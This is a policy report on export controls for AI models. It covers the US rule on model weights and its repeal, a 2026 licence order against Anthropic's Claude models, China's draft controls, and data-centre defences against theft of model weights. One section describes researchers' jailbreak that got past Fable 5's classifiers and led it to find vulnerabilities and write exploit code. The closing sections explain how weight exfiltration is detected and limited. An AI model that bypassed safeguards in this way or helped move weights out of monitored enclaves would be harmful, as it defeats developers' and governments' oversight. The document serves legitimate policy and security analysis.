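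BIS defended compute as a reasonable proxy. It cited research showing that, for a given architecture, performance tends to improve with more compute, and it promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they can know early whether a model will exceed the threshold. BIS considered it too late to control models below the threshold, because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

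These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine, but weaker reasons to presume denial without looking at a model's capabilities. Note 2 only partly addressed this weakness by adding benchmarks.

The treatment of open-weight models looks odd at first. BIS would probably have refused a US developer a licence to send a closed model to a single hospital in Poland, but the developer could have published the same files for everyone, including in China. BIS gave several reasons for leaving open models alone:

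- It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- It judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones.
- Open weights help small companies build products, and let independent researchers study safety and develop defences.

BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would continue to monitor them. It also reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download.

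That last argument is sound, but it implies that ECCN 4E091 protected a closed model only until an open one caught up. The control's value therefore depended on how long that took. If open developers were two years behind, the licence requirement could have delayed the spread of dangerous capabilities by up to two years. If they were only a few months behind, much of the protection might have expired while companies were still arranging licences and secure storage. Large open releases such as Kimi K3 in July 2026 would have tested this if BIS had been enforcing the entry.

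Foreign governments and industry objected more to the rule as a whole. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the 2025 decision not to enforce the rule came amid protests from companies and US partners and allies. The partner list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, so a German company could receive the weights under the exception, while a Polish or Portuguese one faced a presumption of denial.

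BIS answered that sending weights anywhere abroad increases the risk of theft, even to an ally with strong export controls, and that customers in other countries could still use the models through an API. This answer is reasonable for customers who only need a model's outputs, but it does not help a hospital or government office that needs to run the model on its own computers because its data is confidential.

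### The 2025 announcement

In a press release on 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told officials not to enforce them. It also promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement.

The department said on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF version of the announcement, dated a day earlier, used the word "initiated". The PDF was more accurate legally, because BIS had not yet issued a regulation to repeal the rule. The entry for weights, the licence requirement and red flag 28 remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

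Kirkland & Ellis (2025), a law firm, told clients that it was unclear when the replacement would appear or whether it would be stricter than the rules in force before January. Another firm, Pillsbury, later said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A developer that sent covered weights to Brazil without a licence would have broken a regulation that had not been repealed, and would have been relying on a press release and on the government not changing its mind.

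Uncertainty about chips lasted for more than a year. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. The AI Diffusion Rule removed the most powerful chips from this requirement and placed them under the new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether the older one still applied to those chips. BIS confirmed that the older requirement did apply in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

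In the meantime, BIS had tried once to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported. The government's published agenda described a plan to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, which meant the control on weights might survive, and to create a simpler framework for sending US AI technology abroad. BIS withdrew the new rule on 13 March, and Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) could not explain why.

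### GAO's decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued on 12 May 2026, found that the announced rescission was not yet a final action because the department still had to issue a new regulation. The refusal to enforce the existing regulation, however, was already final, applied to every company the regulation covered, and changed government policy from then on. GAO concluded that this refusal was itself a rule and that the department should have sent it to Congress.

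The Commerce Department had argued that the announcement was only a first step and merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It relied on a 2018 court case about when an agency's action is final enough to be challenged in court. GAO replied that the Congressional Review Act concerns oversight by Congress, so the test for lawsuits does not settle the matter. The instruction to enforcement staff also differed from a draft still open for comment, because the department had not identified any further process that might change it.

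The harder question was whether an exception applied for internal agency procedures that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency. The department compared its decision to a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO had accepted that the exception covered this policy, because illegal entry was already a crime and the policy changed only how prosecutors used their resources.

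GAO thought the better comparison was a January 2026 case in which the credit union regulator had stopped requiring some credit unions to report income from overdraft fees. In both cases, an agency had relieved companies of an obligation. Without enforcement, exporters in practice no longer had to get licences for model weights, and cloud companies no longer had to ask customers about exporting them. The department had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to argue that the change was purely internal.

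GAO's reasoning on this point is convincing. Companies still have some reason to obey the law when an agency chooses its cases carefully, but a public promise never to enforce a regulation removes most of that reason. GAO's decision still did not bring the control on weights back into use. Six months later, BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule had never been enforced.

### The formal removal

The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the repealed provisions. The new regulation mainly concerned chips and included a control on data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

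In the regulation's summary, BIS explained the repeal only by saying that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and was formalising the rescission announced in May 2025. The summary did not address BIS's earlier arguments about irreversible diversion or the value of weights. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), did not mention weights and presented the regulation as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around restrictions on physical chip shipments.

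According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept some of the January 2025 provisions: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US rules over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS chose to remove the entry for weights, which it could have kept in the same way despite the repeal.

Closed weights that match no other entry on the control list are now EAR99, and their owners can send them to most countries without a licence. Owners may still need a licence for an embargoed country or for certain end users and end uses, such as weapons programmes. BIS can also write to an individual company and require a licence for a specific item or recipient.

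## Does using a hosted model count as exporting it?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, an is-informed letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular item, use or recipient. The letter covered two models that customers used over the internet. Customers abroad could send questions and read the answers, but they never received the weights. The department required a licence before any foreign person could have the models. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether answering a question can be an export.

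### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of trusted organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

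Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account appears in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused.

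According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to have a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, and for giving them to foreign persons on its own staff in the United States. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that violations carried civil and criminal penalties, and that the requirement had no end date.

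Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled. Legion is a US company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada (The Next Web, 2026). In *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225), it argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute.

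Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter. He exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He did not exempt anyone for Fable 5.

The department withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick based the withdrawal on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, as Baran noted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

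Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and Legion dropped its case, leaving the legal dispute unresolved. One of Legion's lawyers argued in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of "arbitrary disruption".

### Is a model "technology"?

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), is part of the EAR and lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

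The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before companies sold access to large AI models.

The government has a better argument if "the model" means its weights. BIS had classified certain closed weights as technology in January 2025, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers weights the clearest fit for export law. He treats that rule as rescinded, but its entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, was still in the regulations in June 2026. The rule would still have been an awkward basis for the directive, because BIS was publicly refusing to enforce it and the rule did not restrict API access.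 China's 2026 draft controls also exempt API access.

A control on weights would have covered Anthropic's foreign engineers who work with the files, but not its customers, who never receive the files. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could have kept away some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, they asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer fits the EAR provision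 that allows such letters, but it does not settle what the statute required before the department could treat the models as an emerging technology.

### Is answering a query a "release"?

Even if a model is technology, a customer must receive it for there to be an export. For a foreign customer inside the United States, the directive relied on the deemed export rule, which applies only to a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat with Fable 5 probably isn't a release. When BIS revised its definition of a release in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology does not count because it reveals nothing. A Fable user sees the model's answer but not its weights, architecture or source code.

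When a customer abroad uses the model, only text leaves the country. To treat that use as an export of the model, the government would have to show that Anthropic sent the model itself out of the country. BIS supported this reading in its cloud opinions, finding that customers can use a program remotely without anyone exporting it. Mayer Brown notes that companies had relied widely on these opinions.

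The government's most promising argument is that the text a model generates may be an export. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for someone in Toronto, the code has crossed the border, whatever the model's legal status. BIS warned in 2014 that a hosted program's results may involve an export of technology. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition arguably covers an AI model's outputs when they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.

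But this argument covers only some answers. An explanation of French grammar, for example, is not controlled technology. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not list any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they related to. To block every answer on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

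The government could also argue that access might slowly transfer the model through distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities by collecting their answers in bulk. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also recover source code from object code with enough work, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. That comparison helps only with foreign users in the United States, because emailing object code to another country is an ordinary export. A simpler reply is that most customers ask far too few questions to train a model, so the risk might justify limits on bulk use but hardly justifies banning a single question.

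Some of the arguments on Anthropic's side are weak too. Harvard Law Review suggests that the company might have used the EAR's exclusion for software that is already widely available. That is hard to reconcile with the point that users never get a copy of the model. Legion argued that Fable's outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions. But that protection limits the president's emergency economic powers, and Lutnick had relied on the export control statute, which has no such limit.

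### Military intelligence and the rest of the world

Lutnick cited an EAR provision that covers military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, but he applied it to every foreign person, whether abroad or in the United States. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

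According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS had previously used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, and public rules often followed.

The wider scope is defensible because a Chinese intelligence service could easily evade a ban limited to China by using an account registered in Canada. But it could also use an account that an American opened for it, which the directive did not restrict. The worldwide requirement blocked some ways to evade the ban, while also cutting off a very large number of people with no connection to military intelligence.

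### The bill that would add remote access

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which would amend the export control statute so that BIS could regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

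Critics of the directive argue that the House would not have needed to pass the bill if BIS already had the power. The House vote is useful evidence of how legislators understood the law, but it isn't decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and a vote in one chamber does not change what the 2018 statute means.

BIS's later behaviour gives the critics some more support. Its November 2026 regulation on remote access to chips requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. It does not treat a Chinese company's login as an export. Morrison Foerster calls the licence requirement an end-use control. BIS could write one without the new bill because somebody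 still exports or transfers a chip. When a customer abroad uses a model on a server in Virginia, there may be no shipment to regulate.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government had good reason to take the Amazon report seriously. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so completely bypassing them could have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler testified that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. An is-informed letter also takes effect immediately, while an ordinary regulation can take months.

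Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, objected that officials had given only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

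Anthropic had an obvious stake in these results, and its first statement mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the technique in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It could not rule out, on 12 June, that someone would extend the technique to something worse, and that uncertainty is an argument for a brief emergency stop while engineers investigate.

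The jailbreak is a much weaker argument for a rule about foreigners than for one that covers everyone. A criminal in Ohio could use the same jailbreak, and the letter did not require Anthropic to stop him. If the safeguards had failed, a sensible order would have suspended Fable 5 for everyone until Anthropic fixed them. Anthropic's shutdown did cut off everyone, but the department's legal tool applied only to foreign persons.

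The choice of Anthropic also caused suspicion. The Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" in February after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Rozenshtein wrote that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The four House members asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. An administration official told Lawrence (2026) that the company's own reckless response to the vulnerability had triggered the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

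### A nationality rule without nationality checks

Online services can often estimate a user's location from the network address, and can sometimes tell which country issued the user's bank card, but neither establishes whether the user is legally a foreign person. A French tourist in Boston is a foreign person, while a French citizen with a US green card is not, even when she logs in from Paris. Anthropic would have needed to check citizenship or immigration documents, and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

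Business customers make this harder. Suppose a software company in Texas builds a writing tool on Fable 5 and sends all its users' requests through one account. Anthropic can identify the company, but it cannot tell whether a request came from a Texan or a Brazilian. The company would have to check its own users, and so would any business that built the tool into its own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for this.

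With enough time, a developer could build such a system, much as banks check identity documents when they open accounts. It would have to collect sensitive documents from a huge number of people, and a verified American could still share a password. No developer could build it on a Friday evening, and mistakes carried criminal penalties, so the only safe way to comply was to shut the models down. The licence requirement for foreigners therefore cut off every American user too.

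The control became workable for the partial return of Mythos 5 because Anthropic already knew which organisations had the model, and Lutnick's second letter let the approved ones give access to their foreign employees, so they no longer had to sort individual users by nationality. This is probably why Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

A country-based rule would also have been easier to apply. Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, according to Axios. A letter limited to the countries in the military-intelligence provision would have fit its legal basis better and might have left most of the service running. It would have made access harder but not impossible, since users could still have disguised their location.

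Anthropic could cut off access within hours because the model stayed on servers that it or its cloud partners ran. The government would not have had this advantage if the weights had been published or stolen. But the cutoff also made foreign customers more aware of their dependence on Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) notes reports that the sudden loss of the models renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology.

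### Threats to use the power again

Officials kept the option open after the withdrawal. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

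In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He used Anthropic as his example, saying that the controls had come within two hours of its refusal to pull back a jailbroken model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

These threats put considerable pressure on developers to accept the voluntary arrangement. A developer that believes the June directive was unlawful could challenge the next one in court, but it would have to keep its model offline during the case or risk prosecution. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its promises included early government access to its most advanced models and a large allocation of computing power for government testing.

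## How does China's 2026 draft treat model weights and know-how?

On 16 October, four months after the US directive to Anthropic, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls in Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). The controls would restrict transfers of the most advanced Chinese models but still let foreign customers use Chinese models over the internet.

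The announcement contains a draft list and a binding registration duty. The draft list would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November. Companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies. This duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

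The ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December 2026. So a company exporting one of the technologies had to register, but the draft did not yet require it to get a licence.

In Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce says it wants to keep dangerous tools, such as AI that writes malicious code by itself, away from hostile groups, and that the controls do not target any country. Officials also had a commercial worry, and in July had asked leading AI companies how to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's best start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

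### What the draft list covers

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the threshold that ECCN 4E091 also used
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank in the global top ten at the time of export

ECCN 4E091 covered only a model's parameters. The Chinese entry also covers checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), source code, the model's architecture and know-how for optimising it. These additions make sense if the aim is to slow down a foreign competitor, which would need more than finished weights to build its own next model.

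The draft has separate rules for models trained on sensitive Chinese data. It would ban exports of models that provide services after training on "core data", and require a licence for those trained on "important data". China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests. Important data is less sensitive but still gets special protection. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, explains that these rules apply regardless of model size. A small model trained on core data could face a ban, while a 3-trillion-parameter model trained without sensitive data would only need a licence.

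The list also covers agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Rong Zhihui (2026) gives the draft's numerical thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Task-planning technology would need a licence if an agent can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in dividing the job and 90 per cent success on the steps. Tool-use technology would need one if an agent can work with at least 200 outside tools and picks the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. The draft would ban exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

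These numbers are less precise than they look because an agent's success rate depends heavily on the tasks. The same agent might complete 95 per cent of the steps in booking a trip and 60 per cent of those in repairing a large program. Unless the ministries specify a test, a company can probably choose tasks that put its agent on either side of the limit. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mainly wanted clearer operating guidance.

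### Using a model and receiving one

The ministry's answers in Xinhua depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. A company that offers a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app, a web page or a hosted software service is not exporting the model's technology. Installing the same model on computers abroad, which the ministry calls local deployment, is an export.

Suppose a hospital in Malaysia wants to use ERNIE 5.0, a closed-weight model from the Chinese company Baidu. If its doctors send questions to Baidu's servers in China, Baidu needs no technology export licence. Once the draft takes effect, Baidu would have to apply for one to put the model on the hospital's own machines. Baidu could also put the weights on a cloud service it owns in Singapore and serve the hospital from there. That would still be an export, but the ministry considers it lower-risk and would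 allow an automatic licence.

The ministry also excludes "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device, such as a reduced version of a model on a phone. This is hard to reconcile with its general test, because the weights leave China. Officials may regard such a version as a product, or assume that a model small enough for a phone reveals little. In its answers, the ministry does not say how small a version must be to qualify for the exclusion.

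The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. A developer publishing a restricted model for the first time would still need a licence, because the model is not public until then. The ministry promises that this licence will be automatic and says that companies will "basically" be able to export as soon as they file. Unlike the US rule, this procedure would give officials notice of each major release and possibly a chance to object.

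In July, stricter controls seemed possible. OODA Loop reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their weights. The lawyers who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian said that the AI entries had changed over several months and that the published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions. Industry pressure may therefore explain the lenient treatment of open releases, though neither account establishes this.

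The draft could still restrict a developer's unpublished know-how after the developer has published a model's weights. If Moonshot AI has kept its methods for optimising Kimi K3 secret, for example, a foreign company could have the whole model but be unable to buy those methods without a Chinese licence.

### Which models would need a licence

Rong compared several leading Chinese models with the thresholds:

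| Model | Reason it meets a test | Public weights? | Likely effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Published version excluded |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes, for the open version | Open version excluded |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | No | Licence needed for local deployment abroad |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Global top ten | Yes | Published version excluded |

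The ranking test covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which at 1.6 trillion parameters falls outside the size test. This is an advantage over ECCN 4E091, which relied on compute. But the test comes too late to control this model's weights, because DeepSeek has already published all of them.

Of these four, only ERNIE 5.0 would clearly face a new obstacle. The draft could matter more for future models if Chinese developers start keeping their best ones private.

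### Checking the thresholds

The 2-trillion-parameter limit is the easiest to check for someone who has the file. Weights are stored in arrays, and the file normally records each array's dimensions. An array with 10,000 rows and 20,000 columns holds 200 million parameters, and a short program can total the parameters across all the arrays.

File size is a poor substitute for the parameter count. Kimi K3 uses about 0.56 bytes per parameter, while many models use two. A 1.5-terabyte file could therefore hold 750 billion parameters, which is under the limit, or about 2.7 trillion, which is over it. A developer can also stay under the limit by training a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

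The parameter count is also least useful for unpublished models, where officials need it most. Anyone can count the parameters of Kimi K3, but its weights are published and so already outside the controls. Outsiders cannot open ERNIE 5.0's files, so officials would have to inspect them or rely on Baidu's figure.

Evaluators can rank a closed model without its weights by testing it through its API, but they still have to agree on whether to rank model families or individual versions. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, reported that independent evaluators placed Kimi K3 third among model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. If a leaderboard listed five versions of each American model separately, and all ten scored higher, Kimi K3 would rank eleventh with the same ability.

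Rankings also change between training and export. A model that is ninth in March may be fourteenth in June because competitors have released better ones. A company could wait for its model to fall in the rankings, much as a US exporter could have waited for a stronger open model under ECCN 4E091. Waiting would not help if the model also had 2 trillion parameters or had taken 10^26 operations to train. An unreleased model has no public ranking.

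Training compute is the hardest to check from the model, because weights files do not normally record it. Officials have to rely on the developer's declaration, examine records of the training run, or estimate the figure from other evidence. The Chinese government can get those records more easily than a foreign inspector could, because the developers are under its jurisdiction. However, the ministry leaves exporters to judge whether their technology is on the list, so officials may not look at a model until its developer has decided that it is.

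### Registration and the sale of a company

The registration duty covers ordinary transfers, such as selling a patent or licensing a model for use abroad. It also applies when the owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign entity, and to exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The exporter must report its identity, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value.

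Registration differs from a licence, although ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) described the first registrations as an "approval". Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Six days is quick, which suggests that the procedure was not a serious barrier for them. However, Yuyuan Tantian is tied to the state broadcaster and had good reason to publicise two smooth cases.

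The provision on owners and controllers covers a way of gaining model weights and know-how that checks on file transfers would miss. If a foreign company buys a Chinese laboratory, it gains control of the weights, the code and the staff who understand them, even if the files stay on the same servers in Beijing.

The sale of Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, had shown how this could happen. By Rong's account, Manus became well known in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent technology into its own products. Chinese agencies began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that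 it had ended the deal and was independent again.

China used investment law to stop the sale, but only after the engineers had been in Singapore for months. Cancelling a purchase can return the shares to their former owners, but it can't take back what people learned in the meantime. To intervene earlier, China would have had to review the company's move when it left the country.

Under the new duty, Manus might have had to register when it moved, if the move transferred technology from China to a Singaporean company. The later sale to Meta is harder to fit under the duty, because by then one foreign owner would have been selling to another. Whether the duty covered either step would depend largely on who legally owned the technology at the time and whether any of it was still in China. The duty would also apply only if Manus's agent met one of the draft's limits.

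The registration rules do not expressly mention engineers who take know-how abroad. China had dealt with this in separate rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The law firm Zhong Lun, 中伦 (2026), explains that these rules bar investors from using staff postings, technical guidance or training to move banned technology abroad, or to move restricted technology without a licence. Once the draft list is final, a Chinese company that sends engineers to teach a restricted optimisation method at its new laboratory in Singapore could break these rules even if it sends no files.

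Neither set of rules has a clear equivalent of the US deemed export. A Chinese laboratory that explains the same method to a foreign employee in Shanghai has not moved it out of the country, and the announcement does not list such conversations among the cases that require registration. If the employee later resigns and takes a job in California, the laboratory has not posted her abroad, and there may be no transaction to register.

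## How could a developer or an inspector notice weights leaving a data centre?

Licensing rules rely on exporters to come forward, so to catch a thief or a dishonest developer, someone has to notice the weights moving. The best place to look is the data centre that holds them, because the whole file has to cross a boundary there that the developer knows about, and after that a copy could be on any disk in the world.

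### Security levels for weights

Much of the current work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. It identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. It also defined five security levels. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise them by the attackers that each level can probably stop:

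- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading hacking institutions
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has begun to write detailed requirements for SL5, the highest security level. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not achieve this.

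### Keeping track of the copies

A developer that keeps fewer copies of the weights has fewer places to watch. The SL5 draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights inside a "weight enclave", an isolated network in a single building. Only software that the developer has tested and signed can run there. Researchers outside the enclave can send requests to the model through a narrow, controlled connection.

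The draft also requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can act alone.

In October 2024 Anthropic described similar plans on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities. Employees would have to give a reason, use a hardware security device and get approval before receiving access to weights, and that access would be temporary. Security staff would collect the logs in one place and look for unusual access. Anthropic also planned to place fake weights on its systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these, so even one attempt is a strong sign of an intruder.

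Encrypting the stored file helps only if a thief cannot also get the key. In the SL5 design, each AI chip contains an identity key from the factory. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its own software and signs it, a process called remote attestation. A separate server can then check the signature and release the decryption key only to a genuine chip running approved software. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer cannot read. If someone copies the encrypted file to another machine and requests the key, the server rejects the request, which can alert the developer.

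Current chips do not fully support this design. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to help isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial security models exclude physical attacks. They advise AI companies to press chipmakers for new hardware features now, because these take years to develop.

### A budget for outgoing data

Large models take up a lot of space, which gives the defender an advantage. If a developer limits how much unexplained data can leave, it can calculate the shortest time in which someone could remove the whole file over the network. For a 1-terabyte model and a limit of 1 gigabyte a day:

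10^12 bytes ÷ 10^9 bytes per day = 1,000 days

Without a limit, the same file could cross a fast link in 13 minutes. The calculation holds however the attacker got in because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes from a data centre that has sent out only 10 gigabytes. The SL5 draft requires hardware to enforce the limit, so that the limit still works if an attacker takes over the software.

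The limit on unexplained outgoing data has to apply to the combined total from every site that holds the model. If ten data centres can each send 1 gigabyte of unexplained data a day, an attacker who controls all ten can take 1 terabyte in 100 days.

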